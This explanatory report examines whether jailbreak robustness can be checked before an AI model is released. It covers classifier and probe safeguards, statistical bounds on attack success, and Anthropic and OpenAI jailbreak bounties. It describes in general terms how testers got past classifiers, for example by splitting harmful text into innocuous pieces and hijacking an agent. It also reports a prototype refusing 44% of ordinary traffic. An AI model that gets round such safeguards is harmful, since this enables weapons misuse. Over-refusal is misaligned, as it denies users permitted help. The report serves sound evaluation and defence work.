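# Can jailbreak robustness be verified before an AI model is released?

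## What jailbreak tests measure and what a release decision needs

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to do something its safeguards are meant to block. Safeguards are all the measures against misuse of a model: its training to refuse, separate filters, monitoring, and controls on who may hold an account. Developers worry most about requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before releasing a model, developers and outside specialists attack it themselves, which is called red-teaming, and the developer uses the results to decide whether to release it. Most people who will eventually attack the model cannot take part in this test because they get access only after it ends.

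### Safeguards in layers

The innermost layer is refusal training. During post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. The next layer is safety classifiers, separate AI systems that read a conversation and block what they classify as harmful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains its classifiers on artificial conversations generated from written rules about what to allow and block. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past this pair with exchanges that looked harmless to each classifier alone. The paper replaces the pair with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the request.

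Running a second large model over every conversation is expensive, so the same team added probes. A probe is a small detector that reads the main model's activations, the numbers the model already computes as it writes. In the final design, a probe screens all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger check that combines a probe with a classifier. Activations differ from model to model, so each new model needs its own probe. Monitoring comes last, with staff or software reviewing past conversations for patterns of misuse and closing accounts.

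Developers call this arrangement defence in depth, and its value depends on whether the layers fail on different inputs. Suppose two layers each let through 10% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, only 1% of attacks pass both. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set out the general case. With miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the misses, the share that passes both layers is

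p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

At ρ = 0.5, the same two layers let through 5.5%. Alotaibi and Ahmed also put seven safeguards around two small, older open models. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell, attackers did better against the full stack than expected from tests of single layers. Those models are far weaker than current commercial ones, so the size of the gap may not carry over. Even so, a developer who wants to know how well the full stack resists attacks has to test it as a whole.

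Robustness is therefore a property of a model combined with its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products with identical model weights, one for general use with extra safeguards and one for vetted partners without some of them. A jailbreak test of one product is poor evidence about the other. A release decision concerns the release candidate, which is the exact model and safeguards that the developer intends to release.

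### Universal and task-specific jailbreaks

A task-specific jailbreak unblocks only one forbidden task. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks most or all of a class of forbidden requests. Testers concentrate on universal jailbreaks because serious harm usually takes many steps and many questions. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK's AI Security Institute (a government body that tests frontier models), Xander Davies contrasts a single toxic reply with a method that repeatedly yields accurate harmful information.

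Testers differ on how many requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. Cunningham and colleagues require a majority of the target questions in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test by the research organisation FAR.AI, sets the threshold at 75% of a domain's requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) has the strictest definition, under which the technique must turn any question into one that gets the answer an unrestricted model would give. A technique that worked on 80% of requests would meet the first two definitions but not the third. Testers also need a threshold for counting an answer as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer if it met at least half as many points on a checklist as the unguarded model's answer did. A finding of "no universal jailbreak" means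 little unless the tester gives both the share of requests required and the threshold for harm.

### Four meanings of "verified"

In the strongest sense, verifying jailbreak robustness would mean proving it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that cryptographers define security over all possible attackers within some limit on computing power. A proof of that kind would cover attacks that nobody has yet invented. Developers do not promise this for language models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls full robustness "probably impossible", and some theorems rule it out for certain kinds of filter.

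A statistical bound is more modest. Testers make many attempts, count the successes and calculate how high the true attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge) could still be. "Verified" can also refer to a measured amount of attacker effort, meaning the hours or money skilled people spent before they got through. Or it can refer to an inference from a similar system that attackers have already tested. Release decisions rely heavily on such inferences, often combined with statistical bounds and measurements of attacker effort.

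### What 2,000 failed attempts establish

The best result a tester could hope for is that every attempt fails. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses its use in medicine, where a new treatment may have shown no serious side effect so far.

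If 2,000 jailbreak attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test doesn't rule out 0.15%. At that rate, a million attempts, which is not many for a service with hundreds of millions of users, would produce about 1,500 successes.

The formula also assumes independent attempts, which are rare in real jailbreak tests. A red-teamer tends to try one idea in many wordings, which mostly succeed or fail together. If the 2,000 attempts were 50 ideas in 40 wordings each, the effective number of trials would be closer to 50 and the bound closer to 6%. Timm and colleagues correct for such near-duplicates by measuring how many components two jailbreaks share, but their correction counts only successful jailbreaks, so it has no effect when every attempt fails.

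Tests can also record successful attacks as failures. The automated judge that Timm and colleagues used missed about 24% of the jailbreaks identified by human labels. With that miss rate, the bound in the example would rise from 0.15% to about 0.2%. The same prompt can also succeed on one try and fail on another. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), researchers ran each jailbreak prompt ten times, and for nearly one prompt in five, the judge's scores ranged from the bottom of the scale to the top, so a tester who tries each prompt only once will miss some that work.

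More attempts would help with all of this, but they would not change which attacks the bound covers. The rule of three applies only to the population from which the trials were drawn. Timm and colleagues defined that population unusually clearly. They built a space of more than 100 million combinations from 67 known techniques and drew 1,000 at random. A bound from that sample applies to that space, but it does not cover a person who picks combinations with skill. An experienced red-teamer choosing from the same techniques found far more universal jailbreaks than the random draw did. The bound also does not cover adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target's refusals, because Timm and colleagues used only static attacks, which send the same prompts to every target.

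Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model reads). Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The study tested research defences one at a time, so its results don't predict how a commercial product with several layers of defence would perform. They do show that a defence can stop nearly all of one set of attacks and fail against nearly all of another.

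After release, successful attempts are also no longer independent. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone who copies it succeeds until the developer blocks it, so the success rate per attempt no longer measures the danger very well.

### Measuring effort

Measuring the effort needed to break a model avoids some of these problems, because it does not require treating attacks as random draws. Davies uses the time his team needs to break a model. One model took about ten minutes, and another, released six months later, took over seven hours. He calls this a "pretty rough metric". It is rough because the time depends on what the attackers already know as well as on the strength of the safeguards. On the first model, for example, the team used a public attack it already knew.

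Cunningham and colleagues count both hours and queries. Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older pair of classifiers over 695,000 queries, and 2 in its replacement over 226,000, about half the rate. If the two systems were equally strong, the replacement would still have two or fewer about a quarter of the time by chance. The hours also suggest that the replacement is stronger, but they are even weaker evidence. Red-teamers reported an average of 27 hours for each of four universal jailbreaks of the older system, and 100 hours for the only one they found in the replacement.

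Timm and colleagues express an attacker's effort in dollars, using the price of each query and the number of queries needed to find a reliable technique and confirm it. Their figure assumes the attacker already has the tools. It is more useful for ranking models than for estimating what a particular criminal would have to pay.

### The access problem

A public bounty programme pays anyone who finds a jailbreak, so it draws on the same crowd that will attack the model later. This would make a test more representative, but it can't be done before release, because giving the public access to a model is already releasing it. When Anthropic announced in June 2026 that security researchers could submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, the offer applied only "once available".

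Before release, a developer has to compromise on who attacks the model, how long they have, or which model they attack. A private bounty tests the model that will be released, but only invited or vetted people can take part. A test by a government institute brings in skilled attackers for a short time. The developer can also add the planned safeguards to a stand-in model, an older one that is already public, and let a larger crowd attack it, but that isn't the model being released.

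The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* tells developers to reassess safeguards regularly, because evidence that was sufficient at release may stop being sufficient as new jailbreaks develop. Clymer and colleagues also note that far more people look for jailbreaks after release, and those who find one may share it with others who could never have found it themselves.

### The argument from earlier models

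Since nobody can run the ideal test in time, developers reason from systems that have already been under attack. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Attackers searched the earlier system hard and found little.
2. Their search resembles that of the people who will attack the new system.
3. The new system is like the old one in whatever decides which attacks work.
4. What remains is tolerable, given the new model's abilities.

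The conclusion needs all four, and the cases from 2024 to 2026 test each one. Clymer and colleagues base their example argument for a release on similar claims. They require the red team to be more competent than the attackers it represents and well paid to succeed. This is easier to defend than it sounds, because the attackers they consider are novices with less than $30,000. A red team that is more competent than novices may still be less capable than a skilled and patient group. If a bounty produces no jailbreaks, the safeguards may be strong, or the prize may have been too small to attract people who could have won it.

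The argument depends most on the likeness premise, and a medical example from Winkler and colleagues shows how much difference such a premise can make. An old contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 patients out of 10,000. A new agent has been given to 167 patients with no reactions. The rule of three alone gives an upper bound of 1.8% on its reaction rate. If doctors start from the belief that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, and almost certainly no more than five times as risky, the bound drops to 0.11%. The data are the same, so the sixteenfold improvement comes from the assumed likeness. Winkler and colleagues favour using such knowledge when people really have it. But jailbreak attackers look for whatever has changed between the old system and the new one, a complication that radiologists do not face.

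There is some reason to think that models with the same safeguards are similarly robust. Cunningham and colleagues compared two classifier systems guarding different Claude models, and judged that the difference in models hardly affected the result, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. Davies likewise credits the gains he has seen more to deliberate investment in safeguards than to smarter models. But this reasoning applies better to a separate classifier than to a probe, which the developer must retrain for every model, or to refusal training, which is part of the model itself. Finding that two models are similarly robust in one domain also doesn't show that they are in another. Davies's team needed about five hours to break one model on biological misuse, but about ten minutes to break it on other harmful requests.

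Whether the remaining risk is tolerable depends on how much a successful jailbreak would help an attacker. In a draft severity scale from July 2026, Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

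Clymer and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts, times the damage from a success, times the average chance of success over the time that people are willing to spend. The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. If a project would take 30 days with an unguarded model and getting past the safeguards takes another 20, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 50 that he would otherwise have had on day 30. The delay lowers the risk only to the extent that people give up in between. A more capable model raises the chance of success at every point, so a 20-day delay that was enough for the old model may be too short for the new one, even if no additional jailbreaks work.

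## Anthropic's 2024–2025 classifier bounty and the public test that followed

Between August 2024 and February 2025, Anthropic had outsiders attack one family of safeguards twice, first in an invitation-only bounty and then in a test open to anyone. The two groups spent similar amounts of time. The invited group found no universal jailbreak, but the public found one within a week. This was the first clear chance to compare a closed bounty with open attack on closely related systems, though differences between the systems make the comparison hard to interpret.

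### How the classifiers work

Anthropic calls these safeguards Constitutional Classifiers, after the written rules, or "constitution", used to generate their training data. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model without refusal training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. The team then translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in many forms. Without the harmless categories, the classifiers were much worse at distinguishing ordinary chemistry from weapons chemistry.

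The input classifier, which checks requests, also blocks attempts to agree on a code with the model, because the output classifier could miss a coded answer. After each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, the output classifier estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the reply stops if the estimate crosses a threshold. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more innocent conversations, so a jailbreak test at one threshold is weak evidence of how robust the same classifiers are at another.

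### The closed bounty

In August 2024, Anthropic called for applicants in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. About 800 people applied. A Claude model scored most applicants for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

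Participants had two months to find a single technique that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with what a model without safeguards would write, and passed answers that scored at least half as well. Participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once. Anthropic also paid for partial successes, and spent $95,000 in all.

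The team estimated participants' hours from usage logs because nobody had timed them, and calibrated the estimate using 69 people's own reports. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually quotes the cautious end of that range, "over 3,000 hours".

Participants sent in 113 reports, of which 85 were usable, and none contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained answers to more than five, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. The team judged that many of these partial successes exploited the grader more than the model, because participants reworded a question until it sounded harmless and got back long, generic text that contained the right keywords.

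One other report looked like a universal jailbreak, but the team found a software error that had let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues did not count this report because the fault was in the deployment, not the classifiers. Excluding it is fair when judging the classifiers but less suitable for a release decision, since a real attacker would use the leak.

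A bigger problem with using the prototype as a guide to any future product was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team had set it to favour robustness over usefulness.

### The updated version and the automated test

The team then built a usable version. It trained the new classifiers from a smaller model, greatly expanded the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and limited the rules to chemical weapons. To test it, the team generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective known attacks and some aimed at classifiers. Anthropic found that 86% of the prompts worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers and 4.4% worked with them.

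The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. But they wrongly blocked about 26% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions.

The drop from 86% to 4.4% was measured on static attacks, using thresholds the team had chosen to catch as many attacks as possible in its own jailbreak dataset. No single technique in the test got the model to answer all ten target questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the classifiers also protect against universal jailbreaks. They replayed some of the bounty's prompts on another improved version, and fewer succeeded than on the prototype. They warned that this result might not be representative, because no participant had designed an attack for that version.

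When Anthropic announced the work on 3 February 2025, it said the updated system had "a similar level of robustness" to the prototype. This was an early example of the argument from earlier models. People had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, and Anthropic relied on synthetic tests to extend the result to the updated system.

### The public demonstration

On the same day, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online and invited anyone to attack it until 10 February. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no prize until 5 February, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

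Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic accepted the team's technique as universal. It called another participant's technique borderline because that participant had to supply parts of the last answer and adapt the technique for some other questions. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

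On the contest's launch day, VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* mentioned an interface bug that let people advance without jailbreaking anything. The automated grader, itself a Claude model, declined to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic later estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of outcomes.

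Deciding what counted as universal also took judgement. On 9 February, Anthropic's Jan Leike announced that someone had passed all eight levels but nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). Four days later, Anthropic confirmed that someone had found one.

### Why similar hours gave different results

The difference in results may be partly luck. If both systems were equally strong and attackers found universal jailbreaks at the demonstration's rate of one per 3,700 hours, the 4,720 hours of the closed bounty would have produced none about 28% of the time. One discovery against zero is therefore weak evidence that the systems differed. The four complete passes are more suggestive, but participants could use several techniques to pass the levels, while the bounty was for a single technique.

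The tests also differed in many other ways:

| | Closed bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | Probably about 0.4 points more than without classifiers |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 405 invited, 183 active | Open to anyone, 339 counted |
| Feedback | After a report, with one retry | Automatic, during the attack |
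| Prizes | Up to $15,000, less for partial success | $10,000 and $20,000 for the first to finish |

The refusal rate is probably the most important difference. An attacker has to make a forbidden conversation look acceptable to the classifiers, which is very hard when the system rejects almost half of ordinary conversations. Anthropic's results page gives no refusal rate for the demonstration, but in a 2026 review Anthropic says the universal jailbreak defeated the generation of classifiers that raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. If that is right, the public attacked a much more permissive system than the invited group did.

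Anthropic names two ways in which the demonstration favoured attackers. Participants got feedback that quickly told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in a real service it could have investigated suspicious accounts and patched weaknesses.

The crowd's effect is harder to assess. An open contest can attract unusually talented people whom an application form would miss, and one such person is enough to break a system. But most of the invited group had jailbroken models before, and some hunted bugs full time. The two headcounts also aren't comparable, because the demonstration's count of 339 includes only people who passed the first level. The number who tried and failed at that level is unknown. The public had no advantage in knowing how the system worked,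 because Anthropic had described its design to the invited group too.

The payment rules may have affected the result, but the total payout does not explain it, since the closed bounty paid more. Participants in the closed bounty earned money for partial answers and had no reason to improve an answer once it reached half the detail. In the demonstration, the announced prizes went only to people who finished. Anthropic later moved its bounties toward rewarding more complete attacks. Cunningham and colleagues describe higher rewards for universal jailbreaks, lower ones for attacks that answered fewer questions, and a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail.

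The choice of questions also affects the result. In the closed bounty, only four reports contained a successful jailbreak of the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. A universal jailbreak had to work on every question, so one or two hard ones could decide the outcome, and dropping them would have made the same safeguards look weaker.

The two tests differed in too many ways to show that open crowds find what invited experts miss. They are more informative about the change from the prototype to the updated classifiers. Synthetic tests had suggested that the updated classifiers stopped universal jailbreaks, but people found one within a week of public testing.

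### Does a partial jailbreak count?

The software developer Simon Willison objected to the success criterion on the day of the announcement. He was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, because a technique that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps in the protection.

Sharma and colleagues chose the criterion with an attacker in mind who wants to make a weapon but has no scientific training. Such a person needs detailed help with nearly every step and cannot tell when an answer is wrong, so a jailbreak that works on only half the questions would leave them unable to finish.

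They illustrate this with a simple model. A project has N steps, and all of them must succeed. With a full answer, the attacker completes a step 95% of the time, and with a half-detailed answer, 50% of the time. Based on the best participant in the bounty, they assume that an attacker gets full answers to 60% of the steps and half-detailed answers to the rest. His average chance per step is then

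0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77.

The chance of finishing a 50-step project is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, with an unguarded model and 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million, with the guarded one.

The same calculation also partly supports Willison's objection. For a project of five steps, the chances of success are 77% and 27%, so an attacker with a partial jailbreak would still succeed fairly often. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't correct mistakes, though Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a novice could recover from some errors by asking more questions. An attacker with some training could fill the gaps from other sources and might need the AI model for only one or two difficult steps.

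The criterion therefore suits long projects by novices, and is too lenient on the safeguards in other cases. The paper reports the partial results, but a reader who saw only "no universal jailbreak" would not know that in nine reports the model had answered more than six questions out of ten. Anthropic has since added a measure that captures some of these partial results. In later versions, Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions. The bounty still concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which earn up to $35,000 under the terms of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026).

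### Later versions

Anthropic kept testing new classifiers through bounties, including a May 2025 bounty on a system it had not yet released. The team replaced the original pair of classifiers with a single one, then reduced the computation needed by adding a small classifier that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one.

Bounty participants found five serious vulnerabilities in this two-stage system over 569,000 queries, but no universal jailbreak. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, although it is direct evidence that a bounty can miss universal jailbreaks that other attackers find.

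The final version replaced the small classifier with a probe. It refused only 0.05% of traffic, and in about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, participants found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust system they tested. This result doesn't establish that it is stronger than the two-stage system, because at the two-stage system's rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would yield at most one vulnerability nearly half the time. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, and the final test lasted less than half as long as the public demonstration of 2025.

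## Invitation-only bounties on systems not yet released

A developer that cannot open an unreleased system to everyone can still give a few outsiders early access. Anthropic did this in its 2024 bounty and again in May 2025, and it gave two government institutes much deeper access to its classifiers. OpenAI also runs invitation-only jailbreak bounties, but those for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 began after release.

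### Anthropic's bounty of May 2025

In August 2024, Anthropic said it was starting its bounty programme with invited participants so that it could answer their reports quickly, and that it planned to open the programme more widely later. The next round, in May 2025, was also invitation-only. It offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated classifier system that Anthropic had not yet released (Anthropic, 2025). The bounty covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers from the 2024 bounty took part, and other experienced red-teamers could apply.

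The round ended on 18 May. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that it lasted about a week, compared with two months in 2024. A week is short for this kind of work, since the first complete success in the public demonstration that February came only on the sixth day.

Participants attacked the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already public and served as a stand-in for more capable future models. Anthropic's rules for releasing models require stronger protections, called ASL-3, above a certain level of ability, and the company expected some future models to need them. On 22 May, four days after the round ended, it released Claude Opus 4 and moved participants to a new invitation-only bounty on that model. Participants had therefore attacked new safeguards before release, but they could attack the safeguards on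 Opus 4 only once the model was public. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether it changed the classifiers in between.

Using a stand-in was easier to justify in this bounty than it would have been in a test of refusal training, because the bounty tested a separate classifier. Anthropic used a stand-in again in a private competition before it released Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

The 2024 bounty led to a detailed paper. Anthropic's closing update on the May 2025 round doesn't include the number of participants, reports or payments, although Cunningham and colleagues later published totals for successive classifier designs. By March 2026, the programme had shifted to mainly testing released systems. Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a copy of its most advanced public model with its current classifiers, and only occasionally runs a targeted round on classifiers it hopes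 to launch.

### Early access for government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute could see much more of the system than bounty participants could. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both institutes tested several early versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic gave them versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and then adapt it to harder ones. They also received design documents, a list of known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores as they worked. At critical times they were in daily contact with Anthropic's staff.

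The testers found several universal jailbreaks. One disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of patching that attack alone. Others split harmful text into pieces that looked harmless on their own. The testers also built a system that improved attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Early classifiers were also vulnerable to planted instructions, a weakness Anthropic patched. The company says testers found vulnerabilities both before and after deployment, but it does not say which of these examples came before or how many hours they took.

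Without hours or query counts, nobody can compare the institutes' discovery rate with the bounties'. The institutes' extra access also affects how to interpret their results. A jailbreak found using live classifier scores can make the safeguards look weaker than they are in practice, because an ordinary attacker may not be able to find it. Failing to find one with the same access would be stronger evidence of robustness than a failure by outsiders who see only refusals.

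OpenAI made a similar arrangement with the UK institute. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute began attacking its biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI supplied prototypes, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some exposed faults in how OpenAI had configured the product that could let harmful material pass without triggering moderation, and improving a classifier would not have fixed those faults.

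Near the end of this work, the institute could still find universal attacks on the full system, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many moderation flags. It judged that OpenAI would probably notice and ban a real attacker before the attack was ready. The testers had bans switched off, so this judgment about attacker effort assumes that the bans work.

Testers can also use early access mostly to prepare for testing after release. CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT agent to learn how the system was built, then red-teamed the released version. It found two security flaws and combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, which let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but the product was already in use when CAISI found them. Hijacking differs from jailbreaking, but the timing of testing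 matters for both.

### OpenAI's biological bounties

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed only Anthropic as having a bounty for universal jailbreaks in its July 2025 comparison of seven developers. In December 2024, OpenAI let safety researchers apply for early access to new models, but it announced no payments.

OpenAI opened its first such bounty on 17 July 2025, the day it released ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can operate a computer. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to ten questions on biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts. Applicants submitted a short record of their experience and a 150-word plan, and those accepted signed a non-disclosure agreement covering every prompt, answer, finding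 and message. Testing began on 29 July, 12 days after the product's release.

The delay was longer for GPT-5. OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set the start of testing for 16 September, 40 days later. People outside the bounty could test the released model without an invitation, and SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method* describes several groups of researchers who reported jailbreaking it, though not necessarily on biology.

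The third bounty, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), had a narrower target. It covered the model only in Codex Desktop, an application for programmers, and had five questions. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026) dates the testing from 28 April to 27 July 2026. In the model's system card, the document that describes its safety testing, OpenAI says the aim is to find out whether a universal jailbreak can defeat the biological safeguards "after deployment", so that it can fix any problem quickly. The bounty was not meant to inform the release decision. OpenAI also calls it a "public bug bounty program" in the system card, although only selected researchers could take part.

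| Bounty | System attacked | Start of testing | Top prize | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | New classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Before the classifiers' release | $15,000 | Detailed paper |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | New classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before the classifiers' release | $25,000 | No separate result announced |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Released product | 12 days after release | $25,000 | None announced |
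| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Released model | 40 days after release | $25,000 | None announced |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Released model in one application | 5 days after the system card | $25,000, later $50,000 | None announced |

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into a permanent private programme, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward to $50,000. It did not say whether anyone had won the original prize. OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had succeeded and it wanted to attract stronger attackers, or because it valued such reports more.

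The prize rules also limited what these bounties could find. The top prize required a single prompt that worked on every question from a fresh conversation and, from GPT-5 onwards, did so without triggering moderation. A method that had to be adapted to each question did not qualify, though it might still be useful to a patient attacker. Under the later rule, neither did a method that triggered moderation, though a criminal with several accounts might still use it. OpenAI's original terms also reserved the $25,000 for the first success, so people had less reason to look for a second method once someone had won.

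### Private and public bounties compared

A private bounty has fewer participants than a public one, but the developer can select them for expertise. In Anthropic's 2025 demonstration, one team among 339 counted participants found a technique that the company accepted as universal. If one person in 339 can do this, a private bounty with 100 people drawn from the same crowd would have about a 74% chance of including nobody who can, since (1 − 1/339)¹⁰⁰ is about 0.74. If vetting made each participant five times as likely to succeed, that chance would fall to about 23%. One success is far too few to give a reliable rate, but the example shows how much depends on whom the developer invites. Anthropic published the number of people it invited in 2024 and how it chose them. OpenAI describes the experience it looks for, but its announcements do not say how many people it accepted.

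Vetting also changes who takes part. OpenAI looks for experience in AI red-teaming, security or biology, so it may attract biologists who can recognise a dangerous answer, which most hobbyists cannot do. It may also miss talented people without a track record. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests letting such applicants prove themselves in a trial environment.

Participants in a private programme have some advantages over the public. They have permission to attack the system, while an outsider who does so breaks the developer's usage rules. Anthropic's participants also have free access to the system. But the public faces no deadline, and anyone can combine their ideas with other people's published work, which is difficult for participants bound by a secrecy agreement.

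The biggest difference is that outsiders can check much less in a private bounty. When someone breaks a system in public, others can usually confirm it, and in Anthropic's demonstration they could follow the contest as it happened. In a private bounty, a participant who finds a universal jailbreak is not allowed to say so. Participants are therefore about as likely to stay silent after a success as after a failure, and outsiders learn almost nothing from their silence. The developer knows the outcome and can use it, but outsiders have to rely on what the developer chooses to publish.

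The forum post gives an example from OpenAI's separate public bounty for safety flaws. When the post was written, the programme had rewarded six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was the $250 minimum. The author thinks the most likely reason is that the systems were already fairly robust, but says that too few people may have taken part or that OpenAI may have graded strictly. OpenAI does not publish which reports it rejects or why, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. Jailbreaks do not qualify for this bounty. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* quotes OpenAI as saying that it handles some of them through occasional private campaigns.

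### The dispute over secrecy

The fullest criticism of these terms is Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). They argue that most developers offer no proper way to report a jailbreak, that existing programmes impose excessive secrecy, and that developers grade the reports themselves by rules nobody else can see. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, so he knows the system well and would also benefit from a larger role for outside testers.

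The published terms support much of this criticism. Anthropic forbids participants from disclosing any jailbreak without its consent, even one it has already fixed, and decides payments at its sole discretion using an internal grading scheme. The complaint about hidden grading applies less to the 2024 bounty, because Anthropic later published the grading method and its known faults.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found even less at other companies. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a researcher's similar claim that Anthropic does not answer emails about flaws in its models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers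 may stay silent because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them. Their evidence shows that developers care about liability, but not that liability explains why any particular report went unanswered.

Secrecy may also weaken the tests if many capable attackers are unwilling to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote an online commenter who was interested in the GPT-5.5 bounty but thought that signing one was "a lot to ask".

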